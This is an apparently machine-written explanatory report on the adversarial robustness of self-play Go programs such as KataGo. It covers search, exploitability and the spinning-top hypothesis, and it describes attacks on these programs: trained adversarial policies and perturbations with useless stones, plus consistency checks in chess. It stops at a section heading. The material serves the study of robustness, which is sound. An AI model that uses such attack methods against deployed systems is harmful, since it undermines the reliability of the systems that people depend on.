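# Adversarial robustness of superhuman game programs trained by self-play

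## Self-play Go programs and how they choose moves

Adversarial robustness is a program's ability to keep performing well when an opponent deliberately searches for its weaknesses. Go programs have become a standard case for studying it. The strongest learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves, and they beat the best human players by a wide margin. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent. Understanding this result requires knowing a few rules of Go and, fairly exactly, how a program such as KataGo chooses a move.

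Computers mastered Go much later than chess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about $10^{170}$ and the usual choice at roughly 250 moves a turn, far too many for brute force. Hand-written formulas for judging a position had worked in chess but failed in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human games and then from self-play, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed no human games, and in December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation that Facebook researchers described in 2019, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top thirty professionals. A community of contributors donated computing time to Leela Zero, as *Mobile Networks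 for Computer Go* (2020) recounts, and the project released its final network in February 2021. KataGo, developed by David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street, appeared in February 2019, and most of the research on attacks concerns it.

### The rules of Go

A game starts on an empty grid of 19 by 19 points. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing one stone on an empty point or passing. Stones stay where they are placed unless captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. If a move removes the last liberty of groups on both sides, the player removes the opponent's stones first. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next turn.

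In the corner below, X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point. Suppose White's outer stones are safe.

```
3   O O O O .
2   X X X X O
1   . . . X O
    A B C D E
```

Black's five stones form one group with three liberties, A1, B1 and C1, and White has surrounded it. The group's survival depends on who plays B1. If Black does, the group encloses two separate holes, called eyes, at A1 and C1. White cannot fill both at once, and a white stone in just one would have no liberties. It would be removed immediately, leaving the board unchanged, which the rule against repeated positions forbids. The group is therefore alive, meaning that White can never capture it.

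If White plays B1 first, the group dies. If Black answers at A1, the only liberty left is C1, and White plays there to capture six black stones. Answering at C1 fails in the same way. If Black plays elsewhere, White continues at A1, and Black can escape atari only by playing C1 to capture the two white stones. That leaves a single hole of two points, and White plays into it again until the last liberty is gone. This assumes that White's outer stones have enough liberties. If they were in atari, Black could capture some of them first and break out, so the fate of a surrounded group often depends on whether it or the stones around it can be captured first.

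KataGo's rules page defines a group as pass-alive, the safest kind of life, when the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn.

Programs usually play by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in ten short statements on the page *The game of Go*. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player then gets one point for each stone of their colour on the board and one for each empty point that borders only that colour, directly or through other empty points. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp and Taylor allow this as a shortcut, but under the bare rules a player has to capture dead stones to remove them. If both sides passed just after White's move at B1, Black's five doomed stones would still earn five points, White's stone would earn one, and A1 and C1 would count for neither side. Once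 White completes the capture, all eight points are White's, which shifts the score difference by twelve points. The KataGo experiments use a slightly different version, which removes enemy stones from inside areas that pass-alive groups control.

White moves second and receives compensation called komi, often 6.5 or 7.5 points, where the half point prevents ties. A weaker player can take handicap stones. With a handicap of nine, Black makes nine moves before White makes one. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without this rule, two players could capture and recapture the same single stone forever, a situation called ko. The rule is called superko because it also covers longer cycles. The Tromp-Taylor rules use positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board, while situational superko also considers whose turn it is.

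### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero contains no Go knowledge beyond these rules. Its core, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, is a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy head produces $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every possible next move. The value head produces $v$, an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (KataGo's value head estimates the chance of winning, which serves the same purpose.) The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. They start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a cycle:

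1. The program plays a game against itself. At each turn it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations, with the policy head steering it towards likely moves and the value head judging the positions it reaches.
2. The search returns a distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ over moves, in proportion to how often it explored each one. The program draws its actual move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
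3. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$.
4. For positions from the finished games, an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

5. The updated network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss shrinks as the value head gets better at predicting the winner. The second shrinks as the policy head's probabilities approach the search's distribution. The third, scaled by a small constant $c$, keeps the weights from growing large. The improvement comes from the second term. A search over hundreds of continuations usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

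In such a loop, a good move with a tiny probability may never be explored and so keep its tiny probability. Both AlphaZero and KataGo therefore add random noise during training to the move probabilities at the root of the tree, which is the position on the actual board. KataGo gives the noise a quarter of the weight. This helps with single overlooked moves, but much less with whole kinds of position. All the training data come from games between near-identical players, so a shape that neither tends to build contributes almost nothing to the loss. The network still gives estimates for such a shape, but training has barely tested them.

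The method worked extremely well against ordinary opponents. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, and after eight hours AlphaZero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The finished program won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and lost none of 100 chess games to the champion program Stockfish.

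### One step of the search

The search tree grows by one position with each playout. A playout starts at the root and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the value to update the averages of all the positions above it. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which this report treats as the same as playouts. With one visit, the program plays directly from the network's policy head, without looking ahead.

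The choice at each step of the walk follows a formula called PUCT. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version. From a position $n$, the search moves to the child $c$ (the position after one candidate move) with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions explored so far beneath $c$; $P(c)$ is the move's prior, the probability that the policy head gives it; $N(c)$ is the number of playouts so far through $c$; the sum is the total number of playouts through all children $c'$ of $n$; and $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo, that sets the weight of the second term. This term is an exploration bonus that is large for moves the policy head favours and shrinks as playouts through the move accumulate.

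Take a position after 100 playouts, with values on the scale from −1 to +1:

| Move | $V$ | $P$ | $N$ | Bonus | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 64 | 1.1 × 0.60 × 10 / 65 = 0.102 | 0.302 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 30 | 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 31 = 0.106 | 0.356 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 6 | 1.1 × 0.09 × 10 / 7 = 0.141 | 0.191 |

The next playout goes to B. Suppose it ends in a position that the value head rates at −0.60, which is bad for the player to move. B's average falls only to 0.22, because the new value is averaged with thirty earlier ones, and B's score of 0.326 is still the highest. A second such result lowers B's score to 0.298, just below A's, so the search returns to A.

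If we add a move D with a prior of 0.001 and no playouts, KataGo has no average for it and instead uses the parent's average minus a penalty of up to 0.2. D's score is then about 0.02. If the other moves' averages stayed the same, the search would need more than 30,000 playouts before it first tried D. Extra search therefore corrects a misjudged favourite quickly, but is very slow to find a strong move that the policy head has nearly ruled out. Even after the search tries such a move, its average will be wrong if the value head evaluates the positions that follow incorrectly.

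On the opponent's turns, the search applies the formula with the signs reversed and picks the move that looks worst for the program. The priors and values still come from the same network, so the program in effect plans against an opponent that evaluates positions and moves the same way it does. This assumption is accurate in self-play but may be very inaccurate against anyone else.

After the playouts finish, the program chooses its move with probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. For the figures in the table, $\tau = 1$ gives A a probability of 64 per cent, B 30 and C 6, while $\tau = 0.5$ gives A about 81, B about 18 and C under 1.

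### KataGo

KataGo follows the same plan and also starts from random play. Its main novelty was more efficient training. A win or a loss provides very little information about a whole game. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which corner. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict who will own each point at the end, what the final score will be, and how the opponent will reply on the next turn. An error about one corner then produces a correction at that corner. In comparison runs of about two days, a version without the ownership and score targets needed roughly 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wang and colleagues note that these extra outputs speed up training and do not select moves.

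Other changes helped about as much. Convolutional networks, the type KataGo used, process the board in small neighbourhoods, so Wu added layers that pass summaries of the whole board back to every point. Another change varied the depth of search during self-play. At first, a quarter of the turns got 600 playouts and the rest got 100, and the policy head trained only on the deeper searches. The shallow searches reduced the computation needed per game, so the value head could train on more game results. KataGo also receives some precomputed Go concepts as inputs, including the number of liberties (up to three) of the group at each point, moves that are illegal under superko, and pass-alive areas. These inputs include several of the facts that the later attacks depend on.

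KataGo's first published training run took 19 days on about 27 V100 data-centre GPUs, or 513 GPU-days, and produced 4.2 million games. Wu estimates that ELF OpenGo's run took about 74 GPU-years, some fifty times as much. KataGo won 239 games of a 400-game match against ELF OpenGo with 1,600 playouts per move.

The 2022 KataGo network, the target of the first attacks, had received far more training. KataGo's last large private run took 6,730 V100 GPU-days, according to the project's records, and volunteers then continued the training over the internet. By 2022 the training data had grown to about 2.36 times the amount used in that run, so Wang and colleagues scaled the compute in proportion and estimated 15,881 GPU-days. They consider this a lower bound because the later games used larger networks and deeper searches, but they acknowledge that the true figure could be lower if reusing earlier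 evaluations reduced the compute enough.

### Measuring strength

Players and programs alike carry Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. If one player stands $d$ points above another, the expected share of wins is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with a lead of 100 Elo points wins about 64 per cent of games, and one with a lead of 400 wins about 91 per cent. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, which corresponds to a lead of 69 points, plus or minus 36. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and according to KataGo's site, its ratings may be slightly high because its networks play only each other.

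To compare the 2022 network with people, Wang and colleagues had to link program ratings to human ratings. They began with ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record, achieved with 80,000 visits a move, and assumed that at this setting it would beat the strongest living player at least nine times in ten. That placed it 400 points above the top human rating on goratings.org at the time, which was 3,845. They then used ELF's final network, the best network of KataGo's first run and the measured effect of reducing visits to estimate the 2022 network's rating without search at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. As a partial check, a nearly identical network without search ranked alongside top-100 European players on the online server KGS.

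KataGo's estimated rating rises steeply with search. At 8 visits it is about 3,063, which would place it in the world's top 500. Beyond about 128 visits it exceeds every human's rating, and at 512 it reaches 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied the same scale to two later KataGo networks and found that 64 visits were enough to surpass every human. The networks rated 3,951 and 3,967, compared with 3,877 for the highest human rating ever.

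In this research, "superhuman" means having an estimated rating above the strongest human player's at a stated number of visits, though some commentators dispute the word for programs that people can learn to beat. The thresholds are rough, because twenty wins out of twenty cannot establish a 90 per cent win rate with much confidence, and the opponents included players ranked 23rd and 30th as well as 3rd and 5th. In Wang and colleagues' figures, going from 1,600 visits to 80,000 adds about 834 rating points, or nearly 150 for each doubling. Even if the starting point were 300 points too high, the threshold would rise only from 128 visits to around 500, far below the 4,096 that they used in their main tests with search.

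The assumption that Elo is transitive is harder to ignore. The chain of comparisons works only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats the weaker players whom those opponents beat. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but their own trained opponent violates it by defeating a program rated above every professional while losing to amateurs.

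## Exploitability, and why game programs serve as test systems

An Elo rating summarises how a player fares against one pool of opponents. Robustness depends on how the player fares against the possible opponent best able to beat that player, and game theory has an exact measure for this, called exploitability.

### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Go qualifies if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. A strategy is a complete plan for every position the player might face, and it may include random choices. Write $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when strategy $\pi_1$ meets strategy $\pi_2$. The second player's payoff is then $-u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a single minimax value:

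$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same result, so a player with an optimal strategy could announce it in advance without doing any worse.

The most damaging reply to a strategy is its best response:

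$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the minimax value against everyone. Any other strategy earns less than that against some opponent, and its exploitability is the size of the shortfall. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it as

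$$\varepsilon(\pi_1) = v^* - u(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$$

and average the result over the two players' roles.

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 and scissors 20. The loser of each round pays the winner 1. Opponents who always make the same move do as follows against this player:

| Opponent's move | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
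| Paper | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 |
| Scissors | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |

The best response is to play paper every time. The minimax value is 0, because anyone can break even by choosing each move a third of the time, so the player's exploitability is 0.3 per round.

Constant paper loses every round to constant scissors, but a best response only has to do well against one opponent. The table also shows how ordinary testing can mislead. Someone who tried the player against only constant rock and constant scissors would see two wins and miss its weakness to constant paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring exploitability in games with hidden information: fixed test opponents can reward brittle agents.

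Rock-paper-scissors requires random choices because both players move at once. In Go they take turns, and turn-based games have equilibria without randomness, as *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. A half-point komi also rules out ties, so under perfect play the same colour would win every game. If a program takes each colour half the time, the minimax value is a win rate of 0.5. Its exploitability, measured in winning probability, then lies between 0 and 0.5.

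### What a trained adversary proves

Computing an exact best response means working through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go is vastly larger. Researchers therefore train an opponent instead. They freeze the program under attack, the victim, so that it no longer learns. For the program they train against it, the adversary, a frozen victim is simply part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can search for a way to beat it. The adversary's strategy $\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ cannot do better than the best response, so

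$$\varepsilon(\pi) \ge v^* - u(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

If an adversary wins 97 per cent of its games, playing each colour equally often, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47. The inequality gives no upper limit. Suppose an adversary has only partly learned to beat the rock-paper-scissors player above, and plays paper half the time and rock the other half. It gains 0.1 a round, while the true exploitability is 0.3.

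Timbers and colleagues measured how close trained adversaries come to the best possible result in games small enough to compute that result exactly. In liar's dice and Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, the adversaries collected between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of the possible winnings. In a much larger poker game, they collected only 69 per cent against an opponent that calls every bet. Training can therefore miss nearly a third of the possible winnings even against a simple opponent, so a failed attack on a Go program is weak evidence that the program is safe.

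### Why self-play was expected to give robust play

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always equally strong, and it loses games when the copy finds a weakness. Wang and colleagues describe the hope that this process, which resembles a constant attack, would remove the exploits that are easy to find. Mathematical results also supported this hope, because idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit.

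The oldest of these is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and switch only when another move is strictly better. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. Their next move is always predictable, but the averages drift towards one third for each move. The exploitability of the average strategy is 0.30 after 10 rounds, 0.16 after 31 and 0.01 after about 6,800.

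Simple self-play leaves out the averaging and trains each new version to beat the current one. In rock-paper-scissors it would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, with every version beating its predecessor and none of them any less exploitable. As Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out, the procedure assumes that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too. That holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating $f$ and the result $\phi$ between agents $v$ and $w$ depends only on the difference:

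$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

They proved that a game between such agents is in general the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Elo ratings cannot represent the cyclic part. KataGo's training lies between fictitious play and the simplest self-play. It uses a sliding window of recent games that grows more slowly than the total number of games, so games played by older versions gradually drop out.

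In theory, Go is a favourable case because, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden from either player. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) lists what a training loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero needs for such a proof: the loop must visit enough representative positions, the search must bring the estimates for those positions closer to the truth, and the network must extend the improvement to the positions the loop did not visit. The paper also shows that, for a game whose positions vary continuously along $d$ dimensions, one version of the loop reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ in roughly $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ steps, and no method can guarantee that error in fewer than about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$. Halving the error therefore multiplies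 the necessary work by at least about $2^{d+2}$.

A real program can fail to meet these conditions. Its network only approximates the best moves, though small errors need not prevent convergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a weakened form of fictitious play that tolerates approximate best responses. Errors in positions that training never reaches are more serious. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, its copy makes the same error and does not attack the group. Neither side then loses a game because of the mistake, so training does not correct it.

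Even guaranteed convergence may be too slow to help. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, which is the rate in the rock-paper-scissors example. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten moves per player where the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed games with a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \ge 2$. For $k = 8$, the game has 76 moves per player, and halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial and Go may well behave better, but convergence in the limit gives very little information about a program after a given amount of training.

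### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that non-transitivity mostly affects weak players, which would make it matter less. They did prove that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player uses the early moves to signal an identity number, and the two then win or lose according to a fixed table. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so they placed such cycles at middling strength.

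They hypothesize that games people enjoy playing reward practice and also allow many styles that beat one another at a similar level of skill. As players improve, fewer styles remain viable and skill decides more of the results. Few styles are also bad enough to lose to everyone. If height stands for strength and width for the amount of non-transitivity, the game has the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

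Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by collecting many strategies and computing an equilibrium among them, meaning a mixture that no single strategy in the collection beats on average. The strategies in this mixture form the top cluster. The researchers remove this cluster, compute an equilibrium for the rest, and repeat until no strategies are left. A large cluster means a lot of non-transitivity at that level. For rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy that loses to all of them, the top cluster has three members and the next has one.

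Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a training population contains a complete cluster, any new player that beats every member belongs to a higher cluster. Near the narrow tip, where clusters are small, a few opponents would be enough, which would help explain why self-play works so well for programs that are already strong.

Most of the evidence for the shape comes from players who were not trained to find one another's weaknesses. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about a thousand strategies by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and added some that tried to lose. The exception was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, including exploiters, which were meant to expose weaknesses in the other agents. All the real games they examined fitted the pattern,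 but they examined Go only on a 3-by-3 board. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that artificial strategies may not resemble human play. They analysed over a billion human chess games and found the same shape, with the most non-transitivity at ratings around 1300 to 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Neither the small-board Go sample nor the human chess games include an opponent trained to beat one particular strong player. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that seems worse than the others may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly covers.

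Wang and colleagues present their adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, as evidence of a cycle that links very strong and fairly weak players. Such a cycle would count against the hypothesis. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle must then lie within one layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with amateurs, and the spinning top would hardly narrow between them.

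Czarnecki and colleagues did not expect real games to have such clean layers, however. Their clusters only have to be ordered as wholes, and one cycle is little evidence of how many others exist at the same level of strength. The spinning top is also supposed to narrow towards perfect play, which KataGo may still be far from. They mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and suggest that non-transitivity may affect learning algorithms more than people. The attack on KataGo is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but only if the hypothesis is a claim about the general shape of a game. The hypothesis would be harder to defend if adversaries trained with little compute kept beating programs as the programs grew stronger. A steep rise in the compute needed to find an attack would support it.

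### Three measures of robustness

Exploitability is a poor way to compare Go programs. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, its best possible opponent, playing a given colour, wins either every game or none. A program with one losing line of play therefore gets the same score as a program that resigns at once. Timbers and colleagues make this point about chess and suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues turn this idea into one of three measures, all intended to apply beyond Go.

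A human-robust program makes no game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The precise test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and may hand some of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill (a standard taken from patent law). The program fails if, at any point, that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better without hindsight. The observer picks the moment because people cannot be expected to know a program's blind spots. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as that of beginners who waste moves capturing stones that are already dead and so happen to prevent a later trick. The definition also fixes a set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because one could imagine an opponent that beats any program but resigns as soon as it detects a human.

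For a tolerance $p$, training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in at least a share $1 - p$ of games, while using no more computation per move than the program does. Tseng and colleagues assume gray-box access, which lets the attacker run the victim's network on any position but not see its weights or gradients. An attacker who could copy the weights would win half the games with no training. It is often convenient to divide the adversary's training computation by the victim's, which gives the relative robustness. If an adversary trained with a tenth of the victim's computation wins 97 per cent of its games, the relative robustness for $p = 0.03$ is at most 0.1. As with exploitability, experiments can bound this quantity from one side only, here from above, since a better training method could find an attack with less computation.

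Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself limited to a fixed amount of search. At the rate mentioned earlier of nearly 150 Elo points per doubling, a program with eight times as many visits as its copy should win about 93 per cent of their games. If its results against an adversary improve much more slowly than that, the extra search is not fixing the mistake the adversary exploits.

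A program can do well on one measure and badly on the others. Some of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries took little compute to train and exploit mistakes that any amateur would avoid, but they quickly lose their effect as the victim searches more. The human standard is the easiest to check, but unlike the other two, it depends on human knowledge, so it misses errors that no human can recognise.

### The case for games, and the objections

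Go is useful for studying worst-case behaviour partly because the rules decide who won, so researchers don't have to argue about whether an attack succeeded. With image classifiers, they first have to decide how much an attacker may alter a picture. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, and so has at most 362 options a turn. Every ordinary game also has an opponent trying to win, so Wang and colleagues expected a program that played well on average to play well in the worst case too. They chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit. It is far stronger than any human, and its search gives it a chance to notice mistakes before it moves.

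Making an image classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no such built-in trade-off, because a perfect strategy would win with the favoured colour against any opponent, weak or strong. In practice some trade-off remains, because computing time spent on defence cannot be used for ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of general strength when they trained their own defended program.

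The argument is that if even a program with these advantages can be beaten with little effort, systems without them are likely to be vulnerable too. One objection is that Go may be unusually fragile, because a single misjudged group can decide the game and an adversary has a hundred or more moves to steer towards one. A system trained on a broad range of human material may also have fewer gaps in its training than one that learned from its own games, and in many tasks a single error does far less damage.

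Open-ended systems such as chatbots also face different attacks. Their users can type anything, and people may disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. A chatbot can also refuse a request, and its developer can monitor conversations and update the model when an attack appears. In the Go experiments, by contrast, the victim stays frozen and has to keep playing while the adversary practises against it for as long as its training budget allows. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update the victim during an attack.

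Despite these objections, a single program that is far superhuman on average and still loses to a weak strategy is enough to refute the idea that high average ability guarantees robustness, whether or not Go is typical. The attack on KataGo also makes it harder to trust a system merely because it has a long record of success against ordinary opponents, since KataGo had one too. The particular weakness, the win rates and the effort needed to find the weakness do not carry over to other kinds of system. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This is plausible where the difficulty comes from a wider range of possible attacks or an unclear definition of failure, but less convincing where one mistake is rarely decisive or where the defender can respond before the attacker has finished practising.

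## Tests on fixed positions

Researchers can look for a program's mistakes without training an opponent, by giving the program a position and checking its move. But it is hard to know the right move when the program plays better than any person. Researchers can address this by changing a position in a way that should not affect the answer and seeing whether the program's answer changes, or by using positions that a computer has solved exactly.

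### Stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two useless stones inside territory that one side already controlled. Either one player adds a stone and the other passes, or each player adds a stone, so the same player is to move as before. In one position from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers added two useless stones, KataGo with 50 visits played at E11 instead, which saved four black stones but gave up a much larger gain.

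To check that an added stone was useless, Lan and colleagues used an examiner, a strong KataGo network with 800 visits. They accepted an altered position only if the examiner's estimate of the winning chance stayed within 0.1 of its estimate for the original. In the two-stone version, each stone also had to pass this test alone, which rules out pairs of meaningful moves that cancel each other out. Because the examiner could make the same mistake as the program under test, the researchers also made it consider the move that was best in the original position.

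The tests covered two kinds of failure. In a value attack, the program's estimate is close to the examiner's in the original position but differs by at least 0.5 in the altered one. In a move attack, the program switches from a sound move to one that, according to the examiner, lowers its winning chance by at least 0.5, even though the original move would still work.

A single game yields about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the examiner to search. Lan and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the end of each game. If a stone at some point still matters late in the game, it almost certainly mattered earlier too, so the search can skip that point in earlier positions. They also derived a quick filter. Write $V$ for the examiner's estimate, $v$ for the program's, $s$ for the original position and $s'$ for the altered one. A successful value attack needs $|v(s')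 - V(s')| \ge 0.5$ and $|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$, which together imply

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

The examiner doesn't need to search the altered position to check this. If the examiner gives the original position 0.80 and the program gives the altered one 0.65, the gap is only 0.15 and the method can move on to the next candidate. The filter removed more than 99 per cent of candidates, and the whole method was usually over a hundred times faster than checking everything.

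Lan and colleagues attacked four programs of the AlphaZero type, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, on 99 games by professionals and programs. An attack succeeded if it found at least one bad position in a game, so the success rates are shares of games and are a poor measure of how common such positions are. When the programs used no search, attacks with up to two stones succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of games against the value heads and in 92 to 97 per cent against the policy heads. KataGo, the strongest of the four, was the hardest to push into a bad move, but Leela Zero's value estimates were harder to upset than KataGo's.

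They tested the effect of search only on KataGo, using 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games:

| Visits | Value attack succeeds | Move attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

A little search hardly helped, partly because the policy head gave tiny priors to correct moves such as E1. At 50 visits the attacks began to fail and took much more computation. Lan and colleagues regard 50 visits as superhuman, but on the scale Wang and colleagues used, even the 2022 KataGo network needs about 128 visits to surpass every human, so these results do not establish how often the attack would work at that level.

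Three amateurs of moderate to strong club level checked 100 of the examples. In 90 per cent of cases they quickly agreed that the added stones were useless, and they accepted the rest after longer thought. When they also saw the original best move, they could confirm every blunder by a network without search but only 70 per cent of those by programs with search, which suggests that search removes the crudest errors first.

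Wang and colleagues objected that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added moves imply that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. The researchers also pointed out that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's move has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

The first point applies to both versions of the attack. The same player can be to move again only if that player has just passed or placed a useless stone, often when a decisive move was available. Such moves are rare in the strong play used to train the network. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the move history matters. In the E1 example, KataGo's network picks the right move if its input shows a nearby white stone as the last move. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent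 moves, the success rate of one-stone move attacks fell from 84 to 58 per cent, and that of attacks with up to two stones fell from 100 to 89 per cent.

The attack shows that the network's output depends on information that should be irrelevant. Apart from the ban on repeating positions, the best move in Go depends only on the board and whose turn it is, and amateurs had little trouble ignoring the extra stones. The attack does not show that KataGo would make these mistakes in a normal game.

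A related test in chess needs neither the strange history nor an examiner. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program adapted from Leela Zero. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who should win. With 400 visits, the program's evaluations of such equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to +1, in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 artificial positions. For positions from real games, the researchers compared the evaluations before and after a forced move (the only legal one) and found differences of that size in 0.05 per cent of cases.

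These failures are rare, but using eight times as many visits reduced their number only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that evolved positions to make the evaluations disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The method proves that at least one of two evaluations is wrong, but not which one.

### Comparison with perfect play

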